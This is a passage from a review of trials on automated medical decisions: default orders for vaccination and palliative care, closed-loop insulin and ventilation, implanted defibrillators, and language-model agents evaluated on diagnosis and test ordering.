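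Neither study shows how many people avoided illness. The Hospitalist notes that Dexter and colleagues did not measure later disease or deaths. If 2% of eligible patients would be hospitalized with influenza without the vaccine and 1.2% with it, vaccinating 12 more of every 100 would prevent about one hospitalization per 1,000 eligible patients. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a trial would need almost 290,000 patients per group to reliably detect an effect this small. Measuring how many people receive a vaccine is a reasonable substitute when other trials have already shown that the vaccine works.

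### Palliative care by default

Palliative care aims to relieve the symptoms and stress of a serious illness, and patients can have it alongside treatment meant to cure them. It is harder to deliver than a vaccine because a specialist team has to spend time with each patient. In *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients*, Courtright, Madden and colleagues (2024) tested automatic orders for palliative care consultations in a stepped-wedge trial at 11 US hospitals. The patients were at least 65 and had advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure.

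A default order goes ahead unless someone cancels it. Katherine Courtright described this one in an interview with Smith on the GeriPal podcast. At 2 p.m. on the patient's second day in the hospital, the computer created a consultation order and showed the attending clinician why the patient qualified and how to cancel. The order stayed inactive for 24 hours, then went to the palliative care team if no one had canceled it.

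Among 24,065 patients who stayed at least three days, 43.9% had a consultation under default orders, compared with 16.6% under usual care. Consultations also came 1.2 days earlier on average. Under usual care, clinicians could order a consultation but received no reminder, so the trial does not compare automatic orders with advice. Clinicians in the default group also saw an alert identifying the patient as seriously ill, which might have increased consultations even without the automatic order.

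*Electronic Nudges and Pragmatic Trials to Improve Hospital Palliative Care Delivery* (Courtright, 2023) reports that clinicians canceled only 9.6% of the default orders for palliative care consultations, but 45.4% were neither canceled nor completed. Some patients went home or died before a consultation. The palliative care teams also had to choose which patients to see, because the trial did not provide extra staff, and the few hospitals that hired more people often did not keep them.

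The median length of stay, the main outcome, was 0.5% shorter with default orders (95% confidence interval from 3.5% shorter to 2.5% longer). The odds of leaving for hospice, which focuses on comfort near the end of life, were 30% higher, and the odds of having a do-not-resuscitate order at discharge were 40% higher. Deaths in the hospital did not clearly change.

Whether patients were better off is unclear. More hospice care is good for people who want it, but the trial did not establish what each patient wanted. Length of stay, the trial's main outcome, is not a patient outcome. Scott Halpern, the senior researcher, told Smith that the team chose it because hospitals had justified their palliative care programs by promising shorter stays. He said that he and Courtright would not use it as a main outcome again.

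### Did consultations shorten some patients' stays?

Many patients in the default group never saw a specialist, and some under usual care did, which could have hidden a benefit of consultation. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of consultation on patients who received one only because of the default order. *A scalable strategy to increase inpatient palliative care* (Raeke, 2024) reports that consultations shortened the median stay among these patients by 9.6%.

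No one can identify these patients individually, since a doctor might have ordered the same consultation anyway. The analysis infers the effect from the two groups as a whole, using what economists call an instrumental variable. In its simplest form:

overall effect = share of patients seen only because of the default × effect of consultation on them

The default raised the share of patients seen by about 27 percentage points. Dividing the overall 0.5% reduction by 0.27 gives a reduction of about 2% among the extra patients, with a range from 13% shorter to 9% longer. This is only a rough check, because the division works less well for medians than for averages, and adjusting for hospital and date can change the result. But the gap between 2% and 9.6% suggests that the larger estimate depends heavily on the statistical model.

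Both calculations also assume that the default order affected length of stay only by producing consultations. That may be wrong, because the alert could have prompted the doctors themselves to discuss hospice with patients. If those discussions shortened stays, the analysis would overstate the effect of the consultations. Heavier workloads could make the estimate too low if specialists had less time for each patient.

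The method also assumes that the default never prevented a consultation that would otherwise have happened. But a team with so many automatic orders might have missed a patient whose doctor would have asked for help under the old system. Halpern called the method unbiased, which is true only if these assumptions hold. Even then, the result would not apply to the patients who were never seen, since the teams may have chosen to see the patients most likely to benefit.

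### A similar trial in cancer clinics

Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, tested default referrals to palliative care at 15 clinics in Tennessee. An algorithm used patients' records to score their need for this care, and research staff checked the results. Clinicians in the default group had 48 hours to opt out and were asked for a reason if they did. If they did not opt out, a nurse telephoned the patient to offer a visit.

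Clinicians opted out for 31 of the 296 patients, and 166 of the remaining 265 agreed to a visit. In the default group, 43.9% of patients completed a visit within 12 weeks, compared with 8.3% under usual care. Patients declined far more often than clinicians opted out. If appointments had been made automatically, without the phone call, the patients who declined might have missed them instead.

Among patients who died during the trial, 6 of 92 in the default group received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 14 of 87 under usual care. Guidelines discourage treatment this late, but the difference is based on only 20 patients. The trial found no improvement in quality of life, but it could have missed a benefit because about half of the patients who answered the first survey did not complete the one at 24 weeks.

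| Study | Automatic step | Comparison | Patients who received the care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dexter and colleagues, influenza | Vaccine order to nurse | Reminder to doctor (direct) | 42% vs. 30% |
| Dexter and colleagues, pneumococcal | Vaccine order to nurse | Reminder to doctor (direct) | 51% vs. 31% |
| Coyle and Currie | Standing order activated by pharmacist | Reminder to doctor (direct, not randomized) | 73% vs. 15% |
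| Courtright and colleagues | Consultation order | Usual care | 43.9% vs. 16.6% |
| Parikh and colleagues | Referral and phone call | Usual care | 43.9% vs. 8.3% |

Automatic orders delivered more care in every case, but patients benefit only if staff can provide that care and it works.

### Trials that will compare a prompt with a default

A trial under way at nine MedStar hospitals should separate the effect of an alert from that of an automatic order. PAIR Center's *Nudging Effective and Equitable Delivery of Specialty Palliative Care* describes a stepped-wedge design with about 18,000 patients. Each hospital starts with usual care, then adds an alert that encourages clinicians to order a palliative care consultation, and later switches to a default order that they can cancel. The same signs of unmet need trigger both, so the last two stages can be compared directly. The trial's main outcome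 is completed consultations, and the center expects initial results in 2027 or 2028.

Courtright's team announced a larger follow-up in 2024 that will measure more of what matters to patients. It will randomize 48 hospitals with about 78,000 patients and measure quality of life and days spent alive and out of the hospital over six months, according to PAIR Center's *Comparing Optimized Models of Primary And Specialist Services for Palliative Care*. One group of hospitals will order specialist consultations by default. Another will train its regular clinicians to provide palliative care and prompt them to do so. If the groups' results differ, the reason could be the specialists' expertise rather than the automatic order.

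### Why vaccines may be a poor guide to harder decisions

The computer's rule for deciding who was eligible for influenza vaccination was often wrong. Among patients with automatic orders, 42% were vaccinated, or 52% if those who said they had already had the vaccine are excluded. This implies that almost one in five of the patients the computer classified as eligible did not need it. These errors mattered little, because a nurse could catch them with one question and a repeat vaccination would seldom do serious harm.

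Mistakes about drugs can be more dangerous and harder to spot. The 2001 reminder trial also covered aspirin and heparin, which prevent blood clots but can cause bleeding. Reminders raised heparin orders from 18.9% to 32.2% of eligible patients and aspirin orders from 27.6% to 36.4%, much smaller gains than for vaccines. According to AAFP, doctors accepted the aspirin suggestion more often after a heart attack or for unstable angina than for other conditions. They were probably using some judgment about who would benefit, which an automatic order would have bypassed.

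McDonald told Baker that automatic orders would not suit complex decisions, such as whether to recommend a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, to someone with liver disease. An alternative is to automate the referral and leave the treatment decision to a person. In one trial, notifying doctors increased prescriptions of statins at an appropriate dose by about 1% to 3%, Alexander Fanaroff, who led the research, told Healio (2023). In another, his team automatically referred patients to pharmacists, who discussed the risks and benefits with them and started a statin when appropriate. This raised appropriate prescribing by 16 percentage points over usual care, according to CHIBE's *How to increase appropriate statin prescribing?*. The trials did not test the two approaches against each other, and the pharmacists supplied time and expertise as well as approval, so the larger gain does not show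 that a computer could have prescribed the drug safely on its own.

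## Automatic control of insulin and ventilation

A closed loop can make hundreds of small treatment changes a day without anyone reviewing each one, whereas an automatic vaccine order takes effect once, after a nurse has spoken to the patient. Closed loops clearly improve blood glucose in people with diabetes. In a trial of 1,201 intensive care patients on ventilators, a closed loop did no better than careful manual control.

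### How a closed loop doses insulin

A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes and sends the readings to a controller, which may be in the insulin pump or on a phone. Many controllers use model predictive control. They forecast glucose over the next few hours under different doses, using a mathematical model of the wearer's response to insulin and food. The controller picks the dose that should keep glucose closest to the target, has the pump deliver only the first few minutes of it, and repeats the calculation with the next reading.

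The forecast has to account for insulin already in the body, because a pump can stop delivering insulin but cannot remove it. Suppose glucose is 190 mg/dL, the target is 120, and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50. Reaching the target takes 1.4 units in total. If one unit from an earlier dose has yet to act, it will lower glucose to 140, so the wearer needs only 0.4 more. Giving another 1.4 units would bring glucose down to 70, the bottom of the safe range.

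*Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* (Haidar, Legault and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that recalculates the background insulin dose every ten minutes. Like the SmartAdjust controller described earlier, it has an adjustable glucose target and a fallback for when sensor readings stop. The wearer can raise the target by 54 mg/dL for exercise, which tends to lower glucose, and chooses the glucose levels that set off the alarms. When glucose is low, the wearer still has to eat, because the pump can only hold back insulin.

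Meals are harder to automate because glucose can start rising within minutes of eating, while insulin from a pump takes much longer to reach its full effect. A controller that responds only once glucose rises therefore gives the insulin too late. With a hybrid closed loop, the wearer enters the carbohydrates in each meal and the system calculates a dose. Participants in Haidar and colleagues' trial needed an average of one unit of insulin for every 9.1 grams of carbohydrate, or about 6.6 units for a 60-gram meal. If the wearer miscounts, the controller can correct some of the error by changing the background dose.

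A fully closed loop does not require users to announce meals. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study of one such system in six adults. The participants' glucose was in range 67.7% of the time when they did not announce meals and 70.5% when they used a simplified meal dose. Six people are too few to show whether the meal dose made a difference.

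### Advice on insulin doses

Other software recommends insulin doses and leaves the decision to the patient or a doctor. *Utility and precision evidence of technology in the treatment of type 1* (Jacobsen, Sherr and colleagues, 2023) includes a trial by Bisio and colleagues in which 80 people with type 1 diabetes tested an advice system. The system did not significantly improve their glucose control.

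Two similar systems, ABC4D and PEPPER, learned from a patient's earlier meals to improve the dose suggested for the next one. Rodrigues and colleagues report that neither significantly increased time in range compared with an ordinary dose calculator. Patients accepted 78.7% of ABC4D's suggested meal doses, compared with 93.5% of the ordinary calculator's. Rodrigues and colleagues suggest that advice has worked less consistently than automatic dosing partly because it depends on patients accepting it.

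That cannot be the whole explanation, because PEPPER did not clearly help either, even though patients accepted about 87% of its doses. Time in range was 62.5% with PEPPER and 58.4% with the ordinary calculator. The trial ended early and many participants dropped out, so it could have missed a real benefit of that size. An ordinary calculator also suggests doses, so both trials compared one kind of advice with another and show little about how much patients gain from advice in general.

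*A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* (Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues, 2025), a more recent trial, had a better result. It enrolled 84 adults with type 1 diabetes who injected insulin and had an HbA1c of at least 7.5%. Both groups used a phone app to calculate doses. For half, an algorithm also reviewed the past week's glucose readings, meals and doses and recommended new settings for the app. It combined that week's data with what it had learned from earlier weeks, and made smaller changes when its estimates were less certain. Changes that added up to more than 30% needed approval from the study's clinicians, who approved all 50 of them.

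After 12 weeks, HbA1c had fallen by 0.40 percentage points more with the weekly recommendations than without them (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.75). Participants overrode only 41 of the 504 recommendations. But the glucose sensors recorded no significant difference in time in range, which is odd because an HbA1c difference of 0.40 points normally corresponds to a difference of about 11 mg/dL in average glucose. Kobayati and colleagues suggest that the trial was too small to detect a difference in readings that vary so much from day to day, and that the sensors were an older, less accurate type. The HbA1c result could also be an overestimate, since its confidence interval almost includes zero.

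Two trials compared software's advice with a doctor's. Jacobsen and colleagues also include one of them, by Nimri and colleagues. According to *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes*, the trial's 108 participants were aged 10 to 21 and used insulin pumps. Over six months, adjusting doses on the software's advice was non-inferior to having physicians adjust them.

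*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control in Patients* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 149 people with type 2 diabetes in three Chinese hospitals. For five days, some patients received daily insulin doses that software recommended and a physician confirmed, while the others received doses chosen by senior diabetes specialists. Patients' glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the software and 73.6% with the specialists, a difference of 2.7 points after adjustment (−2.7 to 8.0). This met the trial's test for non-inferiority, which allowed the software to be up to 6 points worse.

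Physicians adopted 752 of the software's 760 recommendations, so requiring their approval changed at most eight treatment decisions in this trial. The approval step also caused little delay, because the physicians confirmed the doses on their usual morning rounds.

### When patients don't have to wait for a doctor

Outside the hospital, people who need a new insulin dose may wait months for their next appointment. In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) gave 16 adults with type 2 diabetes a smart speaker that adjusted their once-daily insulin. Each patient's clinician first chose a starting dose, a glucose goal and rules for changing the dose. Each day, the patient told the speaker their glucose reading and recent insulin use, and it told them how much to take. Fixed rules determined the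 dose, and AI handled only the conversation.

Nayak and colleagues call this autonomous dosing because no clinician approved each change. It is still an advisory system, because a new dose took effect only if the patient injected it.

Half of the patients with the voice assistant reached their best insulin dose within 15 days, while fewer than half of the 16 patients under usual care reached theirs during the eight-week trial. By the end, 13 patients with the assistant had their glucose under control, compared with four under usual care. The assistant changed doses an average of 7.3 times per patient, while clinicians changed them 1.6 times. The daily conversations may also have helped patients remember their insulin, since patients recorded taking 83% of their doses with the assistant and 50% without it. The trial can't separate the effect of the dose changes from the effect of the reminders,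 and because it included only 32 people, the true benefit could be much smaller. *Algor-Ethics in Diabetes Care* reports that another dose-adjustment system, d-Nav, also controlled glucose better than standard care in outpatients.

| System | Who has to act on a new dose | How often the dose can change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobayati and colleagues | Patient | Weekly | HbA1c 0.40 points lower than with a fixed calculator |
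| Nayak and colleagues | Patient | After daily check-ins | 13 of 16 patients reached control, against 4 of 16 under usual care |
| Ying and colleagues | Physician | Daily | Time in range 76.4%, against 73.6% under specialists |
| Haidar and colleagues | No one, except at meals | Every 10 minutes | Time in range 69%, against 61% with manual dosing |

These results can't be used to rank the systems, because a specialist who adjusts insulin every day is much harder to outperform than a clinic that patients visit every few months. But Nayak and colleagues' trial suggests that much of the benefit of automation can come from changing doses more often, even if patients still have to take each dose themselves.

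### Automatic dosing against a person with the same readings

*Efficacy of automated insulin delivery systems in people with type 1 diabetes* (Stahl-Pehe, Shokri-Mashhadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the largest estimates for automatic dosing. It pooled 46 randomized trials with 4,113 participants in a network meta-analysis, which combines direct and indirect comparisons. If some trials compare A with B and others compare B with C, the method can estimate how A compares with C. Indirect comparisons work only if the trials are similar enough.

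Hybrid closed loops raised time in range by 19.7 percentage points (13.2 to 26.1) compared with an ordinary insulin pump. More advanced hybrids raised it by 24.1 points (18.2 to 29.9), or almost six more hours a day. The estimate for fully closed loops was 25.5 points (11.1 to 39.9), but only one trial tested such a system.

An ordinary pump is a weak comparison because its user may not have a continuous glucose sensor, so part of the gain could come from the sensor rather than from automatic control. A fairer test gives both groups sensors, so that people in the comparison group can adjust their own insulin using the same kind of readings. If they also have a pump, their treatment is called sensor-augmented pump therapy. This was the control in 24 of the 46 trials, while ordinary pumps were the control in only five.

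The gains are smaller in trials of this kind. The table includes two trials in type 1 diabetes, one of them from *New closed-loop insulin systems*, and two in type 2 diabetes from *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* (Kitsios and Trakatelli, 2026).

| Trial | People | Time in range, manual dosing | Time in range, automatic dosing | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
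| Haidar and colleagues, type 1 | 36 | 61% | 69% | 7 |
| Control-IQ, type 1 | 168 | 59% | 71% | About 10 |
| Control-IQ+, type 2 | 319 | 52% | 64% | 14 |
| DBLG1, type 2 | 17 | 61% | 76% | 15 |

(The gains are not always the simple difference between the two percentages, because some allow for where each group started or compare each person with themselves.)

These studies directly compare automatic dosing with manual dosing by people who have a sensor. They do not show whether a controller that acts does better than one that only advises, because the manual groups did not see the controller's doses.

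The sensor explains only part of the difference between these results and the larger ones. In *Day-and-night glycaemic control with closed-loop insulin delivery*, only 11 of 29 participants used a glucose sensor in their usual care, yet a closed loop raised time in range by 10.5 percentage points (7.6 to 13.4). Their diabetes was already well controlled, which left less room for improvement. *The Artificial Pancreas and Type 1 Diabetes* reports that closed loops help most when people start with the worst control.

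In Haidar and colleagues' trial, time in range rose more at night (from 60% to 69% between midnight and 6 a.m.) than during the day (from 64% to 67%). A sleeping person can't respond to a reading unless an alarm wakes them, so automatic action should have the greatest advantage at night. But time spent with low glucose fell mainly during the day, and Kitsios and Trakatelli report that people with type 2 diabetes gain about equally by day and by night.

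One small trial came closer to testing the effect of the wearer's approval. Jacobs and colleagues, whose study Rodrigues and colleagues review, compared two closed loops that used a smartwatch to detect exercise. One adjusted insulin automatically, while the other prompted the wearer to confirm the exercise and then made a preset reduction. Over 76 hours, glucose was in range 71.2% of the time with the automatic version and 75.5% with the confirmation version. In the two hours after exercise, average glucose was lower with the automatic version (131 mg/dL versus 144 mg/dL), without more time in the low range. The trial was too small to show which version was better overall. They also used different dosing algorithms, so even a clear result would not have isolated the effect of requesting confirmation.

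### Better glucose readings and better health

Time in range and HbA1c are both surrogates, but good evidence supports HbA1c. Kobayati and colleagues note that intensive insulin treatment aimed at an HbA1c below 7% reduces damage to blood vessels. If closed loops lower HbA1c for years, they should prevent some blindness and kidney failure. Stahl-Pehe and colleagues analysed glucose measurements, so they could not show this directly.

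It also found less certain evidence for HbA1c than for time in range. Compared with an ordinary pump, the advanced hybrids lowered HbA1c by about 1.0 percentage point (0.7 to 1.4), but the evidence on closed loops as a whole was very uncertain. Hybrid systems reduced the time spent with glucose below 70 mg/dL by about 3.5 percentage points compared with an ordinary pump, but the researchers had low confidence in this result. They found no convincing reduction in time below 54 mg/dL, a more dangerous level.

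The trials also showed signs of publication bias for every glucose measure, so small trials with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. Thirty-one of the 46 trials had fewer than 100 participants, and most had some industry support. Stahl-Pehe and colleagues add that people who join these trials may be unusually motivated, though they cite similar results from routine use. The improvement in time in range is probably real, given how many trials found it, but a person who already uses a sensor would likely gain less than 20 to 25 points.

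### Type 2 diabetes

People with type 2 diabetes usually still make some insulin but respond poorly to it, and some eventually need injections. *Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery in People With Type 2* (Di Molfetta, Di Gioia and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine trials with 714 adults. Automatic dosing raised time in range by 18 percentage points (12 to 24), though the researchers rated the certainty of this evidence as low.

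Fully closed loops raised time in range by 23 points and hybrids by 13, but some of the apparent advantage of full automation may come from withholding glucose readings from the comparison group. Kitsios and Trakatelli describe two trials of fully closed loops in which the comparison group wore sensors but could not see the readings. In one, time in range was 66.3% with the closed loop and 32.3% with usual insulin treatment. In the other, *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy in adults*, the participants were on dialysis, and the figures were 57.1% and 42.5%. In the earlier table, the two trials that let both groups see their readings tested hybrids.

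Comparing closed-loop insulin delivery with dosing advice across separate hospital trials can be misleading. *Fully closed-loop insulin delivery in inpatients receiving nutritional support* compared a fully closed loop with usual insulin treatment in 43 hospital patients. Glucose was between about 100 and 180 mg/dL for 68.4% of the time with the closed loop and 36.4% without it, a gain of 32 percentage points. In Ying and colleagues' trial, dosing advice raised time in range by less than three points. But the comparison group in that trial was already in range 73.6% of the time, because senior specialists adjusted the patients' insulin every day, so even perfect advice could not have added 32 points. That trial also used a wider target range.

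The evidence on harm is limited. Across the nine trials that Di Molfetta and colleagues pooled, two people had severe hypoglycemia, both on automatic dosing. Deaths, heart attacks, amputations and other serious complications were too rare to compare. In the two trials that measured weight, people on automatic dosing gained about 1.6 kg more, possibly because they lost less sugar in their urine.

In *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026) found that adverse events overall were 61% more common with automatic dosing (risk ratio 1.61, 1.20 to 2.17). The risk ratio for serious events was the same, but its interval ran from 0.83 to 3.13, so they could be anywhere from 17% less common to about three times as common. Ali and colleagues conclude that closed loops do not increase serious adverse events, but the data are too sparse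 to support that.

### How an automatic ventilator works

A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of someone who cannot breathe well enough on their own. Breaths that are too large can injure the lungs, and breaths that are too small let carbon dioxide build up in the blood. Staff normally set the size and rate of the breaths, the amount of oxygen, and the pressure that keeps the lungs from collapsing between breaths. They have to adjust these settings as the patient gets better or worse.

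INTELLiVENT-ASV, a ventilator mode made by Hamilton Medical, does much of this automatically. According to The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a review on a critical care website, a clinician first chooses a preset for the patient's condition, such as normal lungs, severe lung injury or brain injury. The preset determines the target ranges for exhaled carbon dioxide and blood oxygen.

One loop controls carbon dioxide. The ventilator uses the patient's predicted body weight to estimate how much air they need per minute, then raises or lowers that amount according to the carbon dioxide readings. Many combinations of breath size and rate can deliver the same amount. For example, 10 breaths of 600 ml and 15 breaths of 400 ml both add up to six liters. The software picks the combination that should take the least work and put the least mechanical stress on the lungs.

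A second loop adjusts the oxygen supply and the pressure between breaths to keep blood oxygen within a target range, typically 92–96%. Clinicians set the pressure themselves for patients with brain injury.

The software also helps patients come off the ventilator. It gradually reduces support when they start breathing for themselves, and restores it if they struggle to breathe. It can test whether they manage with minimal support for about 30 minutes. Clinicians can override the settings at any time, and they still decide when to take out the breathing tube.

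Early studies suggested that fully automated ventilation was practical and saved staff work. In *Feasibility study on full closed-loop control ventilation (IntelliVent-ASV™) in ICU patients*, the system could run for 95% of patients' time on the ventilator. One of the researchers later worked part-time for the manufacturer, and another was its head of research. *Comparison of an entirely automated ventilation mode, Intellivent-ASV, with conventional ventilation* randomized 24 patients with severe lung injury. Over 48 hours, staff made a median of two manual adjustments with the automated mode and 17 with conventional ventilation. Blood oxygen was in the best range 78% of the time with the automated mode and 44% with conventional ventilation.

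### The ACTiVE trial

The ACTiVE trial tested whether automatic ventilation helps patients recover. According to *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026), published in *JAMA*, seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland randomly assigned patients to automatic or conventional ventilation within an hour of starting ventilation. The patients were too ill to consent beforehand, so the researchers sought consent afterwards. They excluded about a fifth of each group for lack of consent, which left 1,201 patients.

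The main outcome was ventilator-free days, the number of the first 28 days that a patient was alive and off the ventilator, with patients who died counted as zero. The median was 16.7 days with automatic ventilation and 16.3 with conventional ventilation, and the odds ratio was 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06). If a ratio above 1 means more ventilator-free days, as is usual, the odds ratio slightly favors conventional ventilation, although the medians slightly favor automatic ventilation. The difference could easily be due to chance. There was no sign that automation got people off the ventilator sooner, since ventilation among survivors lasted 3.3 days with the automatic mode and 2.6 without it.

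The automatic mode controlled breathing better in the patients with enough data to tell, but these were only 13% of the patients, about 156 people, and may not have been typical. The odds of being in a better zone of ventilation were 1.5 times as high with the automatic mode (1.43 to 1.57). Across the whole trial, fewer patients with the automatic mode had dangerously low blood oxygen (16.0%, against 21.1%), and fewer needed rescue treatments, such as being turned face down (14.4%, against 20.3%). Neither difference remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested.

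The comparison group's care may have left little room for improvement. Its staff followed a protocol that limited the size and pressure of breaths, and they checked at least three times a day whether patients were ready for less support. Patients in both groups were getting fairly gentle breaths when the trial began. The Bottom Line describes the trial as a comparison between automation and expert care, and suggests that the automatic mode might do more in hospitals with fewer or less experienced staff. That is plausible, but ACTiVE did not include such hospitals.

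Ventilator settings may also have had a limited effect on these patients' recovery. About half needed a ventilator because of a cardiac arrest or a neurological problem, and their survival may depend more on brain damage than on small improvements in breathing. Clinicians decided when to remove the tube in both groups, so better settings could shorten ventilation only if they made patients ready sooner or led clinicians to notice sooner that patients were ready.

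The trial does not establish that automatic ventilation is safe, although The Bottom Line says it does. Within 28 days, 37.2% of patients died with the automatic mode and 36.5% without it (hazard ratio 1.04, 0.86 to 1.25). Applied to the death rate without the automatic mode, that interval runs from about four fewer deaths per 100 patients to seven more. A trial would need a narrower interval to show that the automatic mode is safe enough to replace manual control. It should also measure staff time, since saving nurses and doctors work could justify the automatic mode even if patients did no better.

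### Anesthesia and oxygen

In similar loops for anesthesia, a monitor uses the brain's electrical activity to estimate how deeply a patient is unconscious, and a controller adjusts the flow of an anesthetic drug to keep that estimate in a target range. Other loops adjust the oxygen given to premature babies, for whom too much can damage the eyes and too little can be fatal. Trials of both kinds have mostly measured how long patients stay in the target range, but ACTiVE showed that better control of a measurement does not always lead to a better outcome.

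### Implanted defibrillators

The clearest evidence that an autonomous device can save lives comes from the implantable cardioverter-defibrillator, a much older technology. It monitors the heart through a wire. When it detects a dangerously fast rhythm that lasts long enough, it tries to restore a normal one with rapid pacing or an electric shock, usually within seconds. A doctor sets the thresholds in advance, but no one approves each shock, and the patient may already be unconscious when it is delivered.

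In the MADIT-II trial, which Arthur Moss and colleagues published in 2002, 1,232 people with a previous heart attack and a weak heart received usual treatment with or without a defibrillator. Over an average of 20 months, 14.2% of those with a defibrillator died, compared with 19.8% of the others (hazard ratio 0.69, 0.51 to 0.93). That is about one death prevented for every 18 people given a defibrillator.

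A defibrillator that another person has to operate did not show the same benefit. In 2008, Gust Bardy and colleagues reported a trial of 7,001 people who had survived a heart attack. Half of the households got a portable defibrillator, which gives instructions and checks the heart rhythm, but works only if someone sees the patient collapse and attaches the pads. Death rates were almost the same with the device (6.4%) and without it (6.5%). The comparison with MADIT-II is indirect, and these participants had a lower risk of death because the trial excluded candidates for an implant. Still, a portable device can't help in the many cardiac arrests that happen when no one is there to use it.

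### Why some loops help more than others

Implanted defibrillators and overnight insulin control both act when a person is unlikely to. In ACTiVE, trained staff were already at the bedside adjusting the ventilator, so the software had less to add. This explanation is also consistent with the insulin trials, where both advice and automatic dosing appeared most effective when compared with infrequent or poorly informed adjustments.

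It also matters whether the loop controls the thing that harms the patient. A defibrillator's shock ends a rhythm that would have killed the patient, and an insulin pump replaces a hormone that people with type 1 diabetes lack. But a ventilator supports the patient while the underlying illness gets better or worse. These explanations fit the results, but the trials differed in too many ways to test them properly.

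A device that has to act immediately can still act too readily. In the MADIT-RIT trial (Moss and colleagues, 2012), 1,500 people received defibrillators with different settings. Devices set to treat only very fast rhythms acted without anyone's approval, as did those with conventional settings, but the stricter limit reduced the risk of a first unnecessary treatment by about 80%. It also reduced deaths by about half (hazard ratio 0.45, 0.24 to 0.85).

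## Language models that take histories, diagnose and renew prescriptions

An insulin controller or a defibrillator does one narrow job with one or two measurements. A language model can take a medical history, suggest a diagnosis, choose tests and help renew a prescription. Developers have started evaluating AI on all of these tasks, mostly with simulated patients. When the patients were real, people watched the system closely or made the final decision.

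| System | Patients | Who approved its actions? | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRA | Simulated, based on past records | No one, but no real patient was affected | Accuracy of diagnosis, choice of tests and treatment |
| AMIE | 98 patients at a Boston clinic | Clinicians made all decisions about care | Safety stops, accuracy, opinions |
| Doctronic | People renewing prescriptions in Utah | A physician, in the first phase | Physician agreement, safety reports |
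| Therabot | 210 adults with mental health symptoms | No one beforehand, but staff read the messages | Symptoms |

### A simulated emergency department

MIRA is an AI agent, a program that can carry out a series of steps on its own. TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) describes how MIRA's developers recreated past emergency cases in a simulated hospital record system. MIRA questioned a virtual patient, ordered tests, read the results and decided on a diagnosis and treatment. It could choose from more than 85,000 actions, including scans, prescriptions and hospital admission, without needing anyone's approval.

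Another AI played the patient, using the history in the real patient's notes. Physicians worked through cases with the same tools. MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of its cases correctly and the physicians 78.1% of theirs, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a commentary in *Nature Medicine*, reports that the study used 574 cases, of which physicians worked on 311. Over 311 cases, that difference would be about 30 more correct diagnoses.

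Some of this lead may come from how the comparison was designed. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield notes in *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2026) that MIRA ordered about twice as many blood tests as the physicians, so it had more information. Its lead came mostly from conditions with clear test results, such as appendicitis, and was smallest for pneumonia and urinary infections, which are among the most common reasons for emergency visits. The physicians were specialists in internal medicine, radiology and blood diseases or cancer, so they may not have been as good at this task as emergency doctors.

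The virtual patients may have given more helpful answers than real patients would, because their answers came from discharge summaries, which doctors write after they have worked out what was wrong. Real patients arriving at the hospital don't know which symptoms matter. Every case also had one of only eight diagnoses, while emergency doctors have to consider hundreds.

A simulation based on old records cannot measure patient outcomes, because MIRA's choices did not affect any patient's treatment. It also cannot fully evaluate a decision to order different tests, since a record contains results only for the tests that the original doctors ordered.

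### Difficult cases and expensive tests

In 2025, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested a diagnostic "orchestrator" on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It has a language model play several doctors with different jobs, such as challenging the leading diagnosis or watching the cost of tests. With OpenAI's o3 model, the orchestrator solved about 80% of the cases, while 21 physicians averaged about 20%. The physicians could not look anything up or consult colleagues, which they would normally do with cases this hard.

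A 2026 study in *Science* tested OpenAI's o1 model on the records of real emergency patients. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that at triage, when little information was available, the model gave an exact or very close diagnosis in 67.1% of 76 cases, compared with 55.3% for a physician. The difference was nine patients, so the size of the model's advantage is uncertain. The study tested the model alone and used only text, so it does not show whether emergency doctors would have treated patients better with the model's help.

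Models may also order more tests than patients need. In a comparison across 200 cases, the tests and referrals recommended by language models cost 3.2 times as much as those recommended by physicians (Xi, 2026, *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*). Extra tests can find missed disease, but they can also lead to false alarms and overdiagnosis. When a model only advises, a clinician can leave out tests that seem unnecessary, but a model that places orders itself needs limits built into the software.

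The Microsoft study suggests that such limits can work. On its own, o3 spent about $7,850 per case on tests, while the physicians spent about $2,960. With the orchestrator, o3 spent about $2,400 and was slightly more accurate. But the costs were simulated, and the cases were much rarer and harder than those most doctors see.

A model that scores well on diagnosis may still make unsafe recommendations. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes NOHARM, which tested 31 models on 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. The models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and scores on existing tests of medical knowledge were only moderately correlated with safety.

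### When people have to describe their own symptoms

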